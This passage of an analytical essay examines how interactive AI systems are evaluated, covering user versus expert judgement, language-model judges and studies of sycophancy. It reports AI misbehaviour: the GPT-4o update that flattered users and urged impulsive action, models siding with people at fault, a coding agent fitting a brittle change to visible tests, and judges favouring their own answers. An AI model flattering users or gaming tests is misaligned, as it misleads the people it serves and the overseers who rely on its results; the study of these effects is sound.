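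The reversals are real for these questions, but they are weak evidence about nutrition or foreign policy in general. ChatBench, which used many more questions, found no reversal between its two models.

Lee and colleagues also worry that the TextDavinci group may have been better at the quiz to begin with. In a supplementary regression, they estimate that this group scored 54% without a model and the Davinci group 46%. However, the same regression gives all four groups a gain of exactly 8 points from using a model. It seems to assume that every model helps equally, in which case some of TextDavinci's benefit would appear as greater skill among its workers. The averages support this explanation. The TextDavinci group got 58% right overall and 69% when using the model, which it did on a bit under half the questions, so it got close to 50% right on the rest. The same calculation gives about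 the same figure for the Davinci group.

### How users changed their prompts

As the quiz went on, workers using each of the four models phrased fewer prompts as questions and copied the quiz question word for word less often. They included the answer options more often, especially with TextBabbage. Lee and colleagues call this accommodation, meaning that users change their behaviour as they learn what a system can do.

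The changes partly reflected the models' weaknesses. Davinci and Jumbo often responded to a prompt with variations of it, so their users learned to type unfinished sentences. One Davinci user found that "cancer is caused by" worked better than "what causes cancer?" Crossword players moved towards short keywords instead.

Some of the change may have come from the instructions, where the successful camelopard prompt listed the answer options. But every group saw that example, so it doesn't explain why the habit grew most among TextBabbage's users.

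Because users adapt to a model (accommodation), their score with it depends on how much practice they have had. A model that is awkward at first could overtake an easier one once people learn to use it, and Stanford CRFM asks whether the same rankings would hold after months or years.

Recent evidence suggests that most people don't keep adapting for that long. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, followed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot over six months of 2024. The complexity of a user's messages rose by only 6 to 10%, and task completion by 0 to 2%. The completion figure is uncertain because it relies on a language model's judgments, which often differed from those of human annotators. Hicke and Tomlinson also cite work on another set of chats, which found that how people express themselves settles within their first three to five conversations.

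Prompts can still change across a whole population. *How To Do Things With Prompts* (Šekrst and Karlić, 2026) compared 1,000 ChatGPT prompts from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025. Explicit statements of the requested action became 14.9 percentage points less common, as users relied more on the system to infer what they wanted. Šekrst and Karlić suggest that users now have a different view of what the system can infer. That may be true, but in the Copilot data, changes across the population came mostly from new users who behaved differently from earlier ones.

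An evaluator can deal with early accommodation by giving participants a few practice conversations or by reporting their first and last tasks separately. Neither method will make a novice behave like a heavy user. Hicke and Tomlinson found that differences between light and heavy users were about ten times larger than the changes in individual users over time.

### The metaphor study

HALIE's metaphor task provides limited evidence that the choice of target can change which model looks best. The 32 workers had ten minutes to write as many sentences as they could expressing a given metaphor. For example, "That flat tire cost me an hour" expresses "Time is money." They could ask the system for suggestions at any time, and it displayed five at once.

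| Model | Minutes per sentence | Queries per sentence | Suggestions accepted | Edit distance after acceptance (words) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextDavinci | 0.74 | 0.92 | 51% | 4.79 |
| TextBabbage | 0.73 | 0.97 | 56% | 6.43 |
| Davinci | 0.60 | 0.77 | 71% | 4.83 |
| Jumbo | 0.75 | 1.03 | 68% | 5.59 |

Lee and colleagues treat edit distance as a measure of the output. TextDavinci ranked first on edit distance, while Davinci ranked first on time and number of queries. But TextDavinci's lead was only 0.04 words, and the differences in time and queries weren't statistically significant.

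The difference in acceptance between the two models was significant, and it makes the edit distances harder to interpret. Edit distance covers only the suggestions that workers accepted, so TextDavinci's figure excludes the roughly half of its suggestions that they rejected. A model could score well even if most of its suggestions were useless, as long as the few that people accepted needed little editing. Davinci may also have benefited from the display, if its five suggestions were as varied here as in the cat example.

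TextDavinci's users were the most satisfied with their sentences, rating them 4.42 out of 5, compared with 4.33 for Davinci's users. Outside raters preferred the sentences written with Davinci, which scored 88% overall, compared with 78% for those written with TextDavinci. None of the differences in the survey or the outside ratings were statistically significant, so they don't show that users and outside raters favored different models.

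Lee and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.95 between helpfulness and satisfaction, and one of 0.74 between ease and willingness to use the system again. Both figures can be reproduced from the four models' averages, so each correlation is based on only four data points. The study is a good source of ideas to test with more people, but a poor basis for choosing a model.

### Combining success and effort in one score

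When the output favours one system and the process favours another, an evaluator needs some way to weigh them. Walker, Litman and colleagues (1997), in *PARADISE*, proposed a method for spoken dialogue systems, such as a telephone service for train times. It uses people's satisfaction ratings to set the weights:

Performance = α · N(κ) − Σ w_i · N(c_i)

Here κ (kappa) measures task success, each c_i is a cost such as the number of utterances or the response delay, and α and the w_i are weights. The function N(x) = (x − mean)/SD, where SD is the standard deviation, puts κ and the costs on the same scale.

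Task success is κ = (P(A) − P(E))/(1 − P(E)). P(A) is the share of details, such as the departure city, that the system and user got right by the end. P(E) is the share expected to be right by chance. If P(A) is 0.795 and P(E) is 0.079, then κ = 0.716/0.921, or about 0.78.

To find the weights, the evaluator collects satisfaction ratings and uses linear regression to estimate how much each factor contributes to them. Walker and colleagues illustrate this with invented data from 16 users, eight for each of two systems. The regression gives a weight of 0.40 to task success and 0.78 to repairs, which are utterances used to clear up misunderstandings. The final equation leaves out the total number of utterances, partly because it rises and falls almost exactly with the number of repairs.

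System A has an average κ of 0.83 and 27 repairs per conversation, while system B has 0.66 and about 10. Across all 16 users, κ has a mean of 0.747 and a standard deviation of 0.348, and repairs have a mean of 18.5 and a standard deviation of 12.3. For system A:

- N(κ) = (0.831 − 0.747)/0.348 = 0.24
- N(repairs) = (27 − 18.5)/12.3 = 0.69
- Performance = 0.40 × 0.24 − 0.78 × 0.69 = −0.44

System B scores +0.44, the same as system A's score but with the opposite sign, because the two groups are the same size. B scores higher even though A is more successful at the task, but with so few users the difference in scores falls just short of statistical significance. A would score higher only if task success had more than about 2.9 times the weight of repairs (0.69/0.24), and in this example it has about half the weight of repairs.

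Evaluators can use the method to interpret an ambiguous count. If crossword players who send more queries are more satisfied, the regression will give queries a positive weight, so they count as a benefit. Response delay could also get a positive weight, given what Tan and colleagues found.

But the weights are only as reliable as the satisfaction ratings. People who don't realize they have the wrong train time may still give a high rating, so an evaluator who cares about wrong answers should set a minimum for task success first. Walker and colleagues also warn against assuming that weights from one task or system will hold for another.

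### Recording everything but scoring the end

Almost three decades after PARADISE, many evaluations that record whole trajectories still score only the end state. Xuan and colleagues found this when they mapped a selection of interactive evaluations by what the model interacts with and what the evaluation judges. The evaluations clustered around task success, and few tested whether a system recovers from errors or copes with changing conditions. They favoured benchmarks that were influential, widely adopted or used to test leading models, so the map doesn't cover every interactive evaluation.

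A reasonable case for scoring only the outcome is that success is usually easier to check, and any score for the process depends on someone's view of a good process. Xuan and colleagues reply that scoring only success also involves a choice, because it treats every way of succeeding as equally good. They recommend reporting the outcome, the process and the risks separately, so that readers can see what a combined score would hide.

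They give the example of two coding agents that both pass a set of hidden tests. One has found the fault and made a small repair, while the other has made a brittle change fitted to the tests it could see. A pass/fail score can't distinguish them, even if the evaluator has recorded everything needed to do so.

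## Choosing between the user's judgement and an outsider's

Someone who has just used a chatbot to write a letter to their landlord knows what they wanted the letter to achieve, and whether they stopped at the third draft because it was good or because they were tired of asking. A lawyer who reads the conversation afterwards doesn't know either, but may notice that the letter relies on a law that doesn't apply.

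Lee and colleagues argue for asking the user because what matters is how useful a system is to the person using it, which may differ from how useful others think it is. There is also some evidence that outsiders are bad at working out what a writer felt. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025), people labelled the emotions in posts they had written, and six other people and five language models labelled the same posts. Their agreement with the writers, measured by κ (the chance-corrected measure that PARADISE uses for task success), ranged from 0, no better than chance, to 0.45. The study used posts rather than conversations with a model, but an outsider who rates a conversation also has only the text to go on.

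One way to deal with this is to ask outsiders only about what is in the text. *What Users Cannot See* (2026), which evaluates emotional support, told its language-model judges to describe what a reply does without judging whether it was the right thing to say, and never to guess at history or context they couldn't see. That seems sensible, but ratings made this way can't show whether a reply suited the person who got it.

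Users lack different information from outsiders. They often ask a question because they don't know the answer, so they may not be able to tell whether the reply is correct. To judge whether a system helped, they also have to guess what would have happened without it.

### Summaries that raters and editors judged differently

HALIE's summarization study is often a useful example of users and outsiders disagreeing, although it needs to be interpreted with some care. In 80 sessions, 20 for each model, 39 crowd workers corrected one-sentence summaries of news articles, ten per session. They then rated how helpful the model had been. Another 18 workers, who hadn't used the system, rated the uncorrected summaries of 100 of the articles. Three of them judged whether each summary was consistent (everything in it followed from the article), relevant and coherent.

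| Model | Consistent (outsiders) | Relevance out of 5 (outsiders) | Helpfulness out of 5 (users) | Edit distance (words) | Density of copied text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextDavinci | 65% | 4.07 | 4.20 | 12.38 | 4.19 |
| TextBabbage | 89% | 4.15 | 3.40 | 16.34 | 16.11 |
| Davinci | 57% | 3.70 | 3.80 | 14.19 | 4.86 |
| Jumbo | 56% | 3.80 | 3.30 | 15.12 | 4.09 |

Outsiders judged TextBabbage's summaries the most consistent by a wide margin. Users found TextDavinci more helpful, and they edited TextBabbage's summaries the most.

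Density, shown in the last column, probably explains much of this. It is the average length of the copied passage that each word of a summary belongs to. If a 20-word summary is copied whole from the article, every word belongs to a 20-word passage and the density is 20. If ten of the words are a single copied passage and the other ten are new, the density is (10 × 10 + 10 × 0)/20 = 5. TextBabbage's summaries averaged 20 words and had a density of 16, so it must often have copied a sentence almost whole.

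A copied sentence can hardly contradict the article it came from, so it gets the top score for consistency. But it may cover only one of the article's points, and then the user has to add the rest. On average, users expanded TextBabbage's summaries from 20 words to 33, and TextDavinci's from 18 to 25.

The software also gave each model the user's earlier corrected summaries as examples. As a session went on, users had to edit TextDavinci's summaries less and TextBabbage's more, which suggests that TextDavinci was better at learning what they wanted. Raters who see one summary at a time can't see this trend.

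The disagreement may be weaker than it looks. The difference in helpfulness between TextDavinci (4.20) and TextBabbage (3.40) wasn't statistically significant. The difference in edit distance was, but it shrinks when we account for length, because in both groups the edit distance was about half the number of words in the final summary.

The two groups also answered different questions. Outsiders judged whether the summaries were faithful to the article, while users judged whether the model was a useful tool. Both could be right, and they might have agreed if asked the same question. Lee and colleagues also asked users to rate each summary's consistency, and comparing those ratings with the outsiders' would better test whether the judge's perspective matters.

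### Help that crossword players overrated

In HALIE's crossword study, the outside measure was the share of letters that players got right. Lee and colleagues had 350 crowd workers each spend half an hour on one of five puzzles with one of the four models. Players rated TextDavinci the most helpful on all five puzzles, but they got significantly more letters right with it on only one, and did significantly worse on another.

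Players with TextBabbage got the fewest letters right, 47% against 55% with Davinci, yet they rated it easier and more enjoyable to use than Davinci. Lee and colleagues suggest that players may have mistaken its fluent, confident errors for help. For example, when asked who won the World Cup in 2018, TextBabbage answered "The United States", but France won.

That explanation is plausible, but the study is too small to show that TextDavinci's help was mostly imaginary. Only 17 or 18 people used each model on each puzzle. The standard error of TextDavinci's accuracy over all puzzles was 2.9 points, so for a single puzzle it would be about 2.9 × √5 = 6.5 points. Two models would have to differ by about 18 points on a puzzle for the difference to be distinguishable from chance. TextDavinci's overall lead over Jumbo was 7 points, and the study could easily have missed a benefit of that size on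 four of the puzzles.

The study also had no players who attempted the puzzles without a model. It can show that one model's players did better than another's, but not how much any model helped, which is what the players were rating.

### Answers that users can't check

Mathematicians should be better than most people at noticing a wrong answer, and Collins and colleagues' study of proofs gives some idea of the limits of that ability. The models were InstructGPT, ChatGPT and GPT-4, so its findings about their abilities are out of date. But Collins and colleagues also asked participants, before they saw any replies, how confident they were of solving the problem themselves. Some of those with low confidence later gave a wrong reply full marks for correctness.

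Collins and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between ratings for correctness and helpfulness over 261 interactions, which they take as a sign that an assistant has to be mostly correct to be useful. That is probably true, but the same person gave both ratings, and someone who couldn't follow a proof may have rated it highly on both because it looked convincing. They recommend sending the conversations to outside experts as well, which would help to separate these two explanations.

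Other studies could easily ask users beforehand how confident they are. An evaluator could then rely on the correctness ratings of confident users, at least after checking a sample, and pay experts to look at the rest.

### Preferences and speed among programmers

Speed is easier to measure than correctness. *The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether 243 programmers, most of them students, noticed when a model made them faster. Each had 35 minutes to complete as many short coding tasks as possible. Some worked without a model, and the others used one of seven models, either as an autocomplete or as a chatbot. All seven models are now out of date.

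Programmers without a model took 400 seconds per task on average. Those with CodeLlama-34b took 64 seconds less, and those with the smaller CodeLlama-7b took 10 seconds more. Yet programmers accepted 5% of the larger model's autocomplete suggestions, compared with 9% of the smaller one's. They also rated the larger model's helpfulness at 3.3 out of 10, compared with 4.2 for the smaller one.

The programmers' comments suggest some reasons. Many said the larger model's suggestions ignored the code they had already written. Its chat version also took about 10 seconds to reply, twice as long as the others. Each programmer used only one model, so nobody could have noticed that they were working faster than they would have with another.

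Mozannar and colleagues conclude that preferences don't track performance. The evidence is rather mixed, since neither the 64-second saving nor the difference in acceptance between the two CodeLlama models was statistically significant. The clearest result is for chat, where programmers were 23% faster with the larger model than with the smaller one (margin 3% to 39%) but copied code from about the same share of each model's replies. The mismatch also depends heavily on this one model, since GPT-3.5 saved the most time and, of the three autocomplete models, had its suggestions accepted most often.

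### Developers who thought they were faster

A stronger test compares users' beliefs about their own speed with their measured speed. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, did this in a randomized trial for METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen experienced developers worked on large software projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. They listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for each task. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI features, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

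Before the work, developers expected AI to reduce their time by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had reduced that time by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when developers could use AI.

The developers had some idea of how long their work took. Their forecasts for tasks with AI had a correlation of 0.64 with the actual times. The developers reported the actual times themselves, and Becker and colleagues checked some of these reports against screen recordings. So the developers could report reasonably well how long a task had taken, but they were badly wrong about how long it would have taken without AI. Becker and colleagues found this error through random assignment, without an outside rater.

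Outside experts' predictions were less accurate. The researchers described the study to 34 experts in economics and 54 in machine learning, who predicted that AI would reduce the time by 39% and 38% respectively. An evaluator who wants a third-party check on users' beliefs about speed should therefore time people's work rather than ask experts.

The developers may have had good reasons to like the tools anyway. The recordings show that when AI was available, they spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, reviewing the results and doing nothing visible. Some said the work took less effort. Someone who works a little longer but gets less tired might reasonably want to keep the tool, and the trial doesn't show that this would be a mistake.

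The 19% figure is out of date. It came from 16 people working on code they knew very well, and its margin of error ran from 2% to 39%, according to an update from METR (2026). METR's later estimates, from work with newer tools, point towards AI saving time, but METR is changing the study design because many developers had become so unwilling to work without AI. Even with newer tools, users still have to guess how long the work would have taken without them.

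### Perceived and measured benefit since then

People make the same kind of error on simpler tasks. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, ran three studies with 2,691 people and 24 tasks, such as adding two numbers or naming five Olympic medalists. People predicted that a chatbot would save them an average of 55.7 seconds per task. When other people did the tasks, those with the chatbot were only 7.5 seconds faster, a difference that could be due to chance. On the easier versions of the tasks, those with the chatbot were 10 seconds slower.

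People accurately predicted how long they would take working alone, estimating 99 seconds against an actual 94. But they expected to take 43 seconds with the chatbot and took 86. They spent 49 of those seconds writing the prompt, a step they may not have thought about when they imagined using the chatbot.

The people who made the predictions didn't do the tasks, so this comparison doesn't show that anyone misjudged an experience they had just had. Another of the studies, by Yu and colleagues, comes closer to showing this. Some people did two tasks with a chatbot and others did them alone, and then everyone chose how to do two easy ones. Those who had used the chatbot chose it for 44.5% of the easy tasks, compared with 27.7% for the others. Using it had also made them less likely to agree, correctly, that the tasks were faster to do alone.

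People were better at predicting effort. On a seven-point scale, they expected the effort of working with the chatbot to be 1.76, and those who worked with it rated it 1.74. They still overestimated how much effort it would save, because they expected working alone to be harder than it was.

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median reported increase in the value of their work was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. METR distinguishes speed from value because people may use AI for low-value tasks that it speeds up, such as making an elaborate dashboard for a small dataset.

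METR doubts that the gains are as large as people reported. Seven respondents reported a tenfold or greater increase in value on at least two questions. METR could inspect the work of two of them and concluded that both were exaggerating. Its own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they remembered the earlier trial. Nobody timed these 349 people with and without AI, so the survey can't show how much of the reported gain is real, though much of it may be with the models of 2026.

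### Language models as outside judges

Outside raters are expensive, so evaluators increasingly have a language model score a conversation or choose the better of two answers. In HALIE's terms, this is another third-party judgement, and the model, like a human outsider, has trouble knowing what the user wanted.

Developers often defend such a judge by reporting how often it agrees with people. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 models as judges and found that on MT-Bench, about 85% agreement with human raters corresponds to a κ of only about 0.48. They attribute the difference to chance agreement, which can explain only part of it. If each of two answers wins about half the time, chance agreement is 0.5, and an agreement of 0.85 gives κ = (0.85 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.7. The rest probably comes from ties, because they exclude cases that people called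 a tie when they calculate the 85%, but apparently not when they calculate κ. Either way, a judge with 85% agreement may be much less reliable when two answers are close.

Judges can also favour an answer for reasons unrelated to its quality, and the best-known of these biases favours the answer in a certain position. An unbiased judge that sees every pair in both orders would give the answer shown first 50% of the wins. The 21 judges' shares differed from that by between 0.2 and 19 percentage points. Two judges with a bias of more than 12 points, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B, were also among the most consistent when they judged the same pair again. A judge that always picked the first answer would be perfectly consistent, so repeating a judgement is a poor way to detect bias, and swapping the answers is a better one.

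Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, use a measure that separates bias from inconsistency. They send a judge the same prompt twice, and then once more with a change that shouldn't matter, such as a fake citation added to the worse answer. The bias is

E = CR − RR

where CR is the share of verdicts that stay the same when the prompt is repeated, and RR is the share that stay the same after the change. If a judge gives the same verdict on 95% of repeats but on only 80% of the changed prompts, E is 15 points.

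In the study by Lukassen and colleagues, the five judges from 2026, which included GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, hardly ever changed their verdict when the answers swapped places. The researchers also tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each possible verdict instead of writing text, and cost about a thirty-seventh as much. All eight were sensitive to the order of the answers. When the better answer had an emotional tone, the accuracy of a typical one fell from 99% to 42%.

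The evidence on length is less clear. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between answer length and the verdict. But in *Judging the Judges* (2026), most models rated longer answers higher, though Claude Sonnet 4 rated shorter ones higher, and some models favoured length even when the extra text was filler. A judge might show little bias on ordinary answers and still overrate deliberately padded ones. Some judges also favour their own answers, as *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found for models that handle images as well as text. An evaluator should therefore avoid using a model to judge comparisons that include its own answers.

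Even an unbiased judge might not know what users think. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) asked four language models to predict which parts of personalized research reports real users had disliked. The models could see papers the users had chosen and examples of their earlier reactions. Users had liked two out of every three items in the test, so always guessing "liked" would have been right two-thirds of the time, and none of the four models did better.

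Human outsiders may not do much better. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), pairs of people read two conversations and guessed which system the user would find more satisfying, or said that the two were about the same. They agreed with each other 47% of the time, and with two language-model judges 59% of the time. Both figures compare one outsider with another, so they don't show that the models are good judges of the user's satisfaction. Part of the difference comes from ties, which people chose in 22% of their ratings and the models rarely chose.

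### Matching the judge to the claim

The choice of perspective depends mostly on who is in a position to know whether a claim is true.

| Claim about the system | Best evidence | Main weakness of the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Its answers are correct | An answer key, or experts who read the conversations | Users may not be able to check the answers |
| It saves time | Timed work with and without the system | Users have to guess how long the work would have taken without it |
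| It makes work less tiring or more pleasant | Users' ratings soon after the work | Outsiders can only infer this from what users typed and did |
| It gave people what they wanted | Users' ratings, ideally after they have acted on the answer | Outsiders may not know what users wanted |

A language-model judge can do some of the work in the first row, if the evaluator has compared it with experts on the same kind of conversation and checked it for bias. It shouldn't replace users in the last two rows unless it has been shown to predict what real users say.

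Users' ratings have a further weakness, which the next section discusses: people may like a system because it flatters them.

When users and outsiders disagree, the evaluator should first check whether they judged the same thing and whether the difference is larger than chance would produce. Both are doubtful in HALIE's summarization study. If the disagreement remains, it helps to give each side the information it lacked. Outsiders can read a short note the user wrote beforehand about what they wanted, and users can see the errors an expert found and then rate the system again. A user who lowers their rating had probably missed the errors, while one who doesn't may have found the answer useful despite them, like the participant in Collins and colleagues' study who got a flawed proof with the right structure.

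Some disagreements will remain because users and outsiders care about different things, and averaging their scores would then hide differences that a buyer needs to know about. A website that publishes summaries without checking them should give more weight to the outsiders, who found 89% of TextBabbage's summaries consistent and only 65% of TextDavinci's. A newsroom where an editor corrects every summary might still prefer TextDavinci, because its summaries needed less work.

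## Choosing between quality and preference

A reader can dislike a story and still think it is good, so an evaluator who plans to measure only quality or only preference needs to know which one the decision depends on.

### When preference is the goal

Sometimes the evaluator wants to measure preference. People do crosswords for fun, so an assistant that filled in the whole grid would raise their accuracy but spoil the puzzle. One player in HALIE's crossword study, who had the rather unhelpful Davinci model, said the task might be less fun if the AI supplied every answer. In the metaphor study, Lee and colleagues also asked people whether their sentences felt like their own. Only the writer can answer that, and for someone preparing a wedding speech, it may matter more than whether an outsider likes the sentences.

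In other cases, evaluators use preference as a proxy for quality. A clinic that asks patients to rate a chatbot's advice probably does so because it can't afford to have doctors check every answer. An evaluator can tell the two cases apart by imagining that the ratings turn out to be unrelated to accuracy. The clinic would have to stop relying on them, while a crossword publisher would still want to know which assistant people enjoyed.

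### HALIE's social dialogue study

Lee and colleagues wanted to know whether people prefer the model they rate best on most measures. They had 189 crowd workers chat with the four models about everyday social situations, which were described to the workers but not to the models. The workers then marked individual replies that, for instance, didn't make sense or weren't specific to what the worker had said. If someone says they love tennis, "That's nice" isn't specific, but a reply about Roger Federer is.

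| Model | Fluent | Sensible | Specific | Human | Interesting | Inclination to continue | Would talk again (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextDavinci | 93% | 94% | 83% | 37% | 36% | 91% | 4.09 |
| TextBabbage | 90% | 84% | 81% | 29% | 30% | 88% | 3.35 |
| Davinci | 92% | 89% | 92% | 24% | 27% | 91% | 3.80 |
| Jumbo | 89% | 86% | 84% | 24% | 32% | 87% | 3.21 |

TextDavinci led on most measures, but Davinci's replies were more specific, and the two tied on inclination to continue.

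Workers marked the replies that made them *not* want to talk with the chatbot again. The 91% is the share of replies they left unmarked, not the share of users who wanted to keep talking. All four models scored between 87% and 91%, so this measure hardly separates them. On whether users would talk to the chatbot again, TextDavinci did somewhat better than Davinci, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

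Lee and colleagues suggest that people were as willing to continue with Davinci because its replies were the most specific, but the study wasn't designed to test this. Jumbo's replies were about as specific as TextDavinci's, yet Jumbo had the lowest inclination score. Fluency fits the inclination scores better, so replies that didn't sound human may have put people off. With only four models, neither pattern is strong evidence. The marks on individual replies would allow a better test. If Lee and colleagues are right, specific replies should put people off less often than generic replies from the same model.

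The study supports the more modest conclusion that a lead on most quality measures doesn't guarantee a clear lead in preference. An evaluator who averaged all the columns would choose TextDavinci without noticing that users were about as willing to continue with Davinci.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Preference can also mislead an evaluator who uses it to decide whether a model is ready for release. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. By the following Monday, OpenAI was withdrawing the update because the model had become sycophantic, meaning it flattered users or agreed with them too readily. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

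OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. One affected reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns to write replies that receive high scores. OpenAI added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. In an early assessment, it said it believed the changes together had weakened its main score, which had been limiting sycophancy, but it gave no figures for how much each change contributed.

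Before the release, OpenAI's automatic tests generally looked good. So did its A/B tests, in which a small number of users try the new version and OpenAI looks at their thumbs ratings, choices between replies and usage. But some of the expert testers who talk with each model before launch said that the new version's behaviour felt slightly off. They didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because users who tried it had liked it, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

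The A/B tests were a poor check on this change because thumbs ratings were used in both training and testing. A model that had learned to win approval would therefore tend to pass. Testing it on more users would have measured approval more precisely, but wouldn't have shown whether the approval was deserved.

A few days earlier, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. In it, the company promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight and to let users choose from several default personalities. In the second account, it also promised to add tests for sycophancy, take hands-on testing more seriously, and block a launch over problems with a model's behaviour even when A/B tests look good. The last promise is probably the most important because it lets other evidence overrule what users like, whereas long-term satisfaction is still a preference,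 only measured later.

### How people rate models that take their side

The GPT-4o case shows that users can approve of a sycophantic model, but it does not show how the model affects their judgement. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured both in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first gave 11 models posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had judged the poster to be at fault in every post chosen, but the models took the poster's side in 51% of cases on average. In one post, described by the news site The Decoder, someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top human reply explained that visitors are supposed to take their rubbish with them, while GPT-4o called the poster's intention to clean up "commendable".

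In two experiments with 1,605 people, participants imagined being at fault in a conflict and read a reply that either took their side or didn't. In a third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives in an eight-turn chat with a model that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. Those who got the endorsing model rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right on a seven-point scale and 0.49 points less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they rated its replies about half a point higher for quality and their likelihood of using it again about 0.6 points higher.

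Knowing that the advice came from an AI didn't protect people. In one of the experiments with imagined conflicts, participants rated a reply lower when told that an AI had written it, but the reply influenced their judgement just as much.

An evaluator who relied on these ratings would have picked the model that made people less willing to apologize. The comparison had no neutral condition, so it doesn't show how much of the difference came from one model's endorsement and how much from the other's disapproval. Cheng and colleagues left one out because people often took neutral replies as approval. In the real conflicts, some participants may also have been right to think they had done nothing wrong.

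In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) did use a neutral model, which offered several perspectives without taking sides. In one experiment, 1,099 people considered conflicts with either the sycophantic model or the neutral one. After a single conversation, the sycophantic model hadn't made people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. This suggests that some of the effect Cheng and colleagues found was due to disapproval, although the two studies didn't ask exactly the same questions.

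People preferred the sycophantic model even to this neutral alternative. In another experiment, 500 people had a short conversation with each of three unlabelled models, one sycophantic, one neutral and one that challenged them. When asked which they would most want to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it were especially likely to say that it had understood them best, but no more likely than people who chose another model to say that their choice gave the most useful advice.

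The same split appeared in a separate experiment with 391 people. They rated the sycophantic model 0.73 standard deviations higher than the neutral one for validation and 0.54 higher for understanding and care, with no detectable difference for practical advice. People could apparently tell comfort from advice when they rated each separately, a distinction that a single overall rating would have hidden.

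### Whether users want even more flattery

If people always preferred the more sycophantic model, developers who followed their preferences would have a reason to keep making models more sycophantic. Two recent studies suggest that people's preference for sycophancy has a limit.

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. The objective version was told to put accuracy before agreement while remaining respectful, one version was told to be mildly sycophantic, another was told to be strongly sycophantic, and the default version got no such instructions. Naveed and Fain tested how often each version ended up with the right answer after a simulated user had repeatedly argued for a wrong one. Then 200 people each discussed policies, such as a four-day working week, with one of the versions, and another 198 each got feedback from one of them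 on emails they had written.

| Version | Right answers under pressure | Satisfaction compared with objective version (five-point scale) | Respect compared with objective version (five-point scale) | Improvement in emails (scored from 0 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | – | – | 0.34 |
| Default | 59.6% | +0.64 | +0.78 | 0.29 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | +0.47 | +0.71 | 0.32 |
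| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | +0.52 | +0.81 | 0.24 |

People found the objective version less satisfying and less respectful than any of the others, but they didn't rate either sycophantic version significantly above the default. The default may already have been agreeable enough. On one test with two possible answers, the default matched the user's stated view 72% of the time, compared with the 50% expected of a neutral model. The quality of the final emails didn't differ significantly between versions.

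These results don't show that people prefer wrong answers. The policy questions had no agreed right answer, and participants never saw the test in which the models gave up correct answers. Naveed and Fain also note that their instructions changed the models' tone as well as how much they agreed, so people may have disliked how the objective version disagreed rather than the disagreement itself.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, provide the best evidence for trusting users. They gave 1,510 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then either decided without help, talked to an ordinary chatbot, or talked to one instructed to be more sycophantic.

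Even the ordinary chatbot was biased, with 62% of the considerations it raised supporting the participant's leaning. After its advice, people leaning towards a higher choice lowered it by 0.113 standard deviations on average, and people leaning towards a lower one raised it by 0.103, so the gap between them shrank by 0.216. Most of the 249 researchers surveyed had expected such advice to widen the gap. People also became more accurate on tasks with a correct answer. With the more sycophantic chatbot, the gap shrank by only 0.033, which could be due to chance.

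Participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot slightly lower, by 0.07 points for usefulness and 0.03 points for enjoyment on five-point scales. These ratings correctly favored the less sycophantic chatbot, but the differences were small even though the extra sycophancy removed about 85% of the effect on people's choices.

A typical user study would miss a difference that small. Conlon and Schwardmann had about 10,000 conversations, which gave the usefulness difference a standard error of 0.017 points. With 200 conversations, the standard error would be roughly 0.017 × √(10,000/200), or 0.12 points, which is larger than the difference.

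### Whether users' preferences should decide

One view is that users should have the final say. People talk to chatbots for their own purposes, and an evaluator who overrules them is claiming to know those purposes better than they do. Someone whose partner has just left may want sympathy and know that it isn't advice. OpenAI similarly argues that no single default can suit everyone and that users should have more control over how ChatGPT behaves.

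Conlon and Schwardmann's results support this view, since their participants got useful information from a biased adviser and didn't ask for more bias. People who used AI at least weekly benefited more from the ordinary chatbot, which narrowed the gap between them further, perhaps because they had learned to discount its agreement. It also matters who would overrule the users. This would often be the developer, whose interests may differ from theirs.

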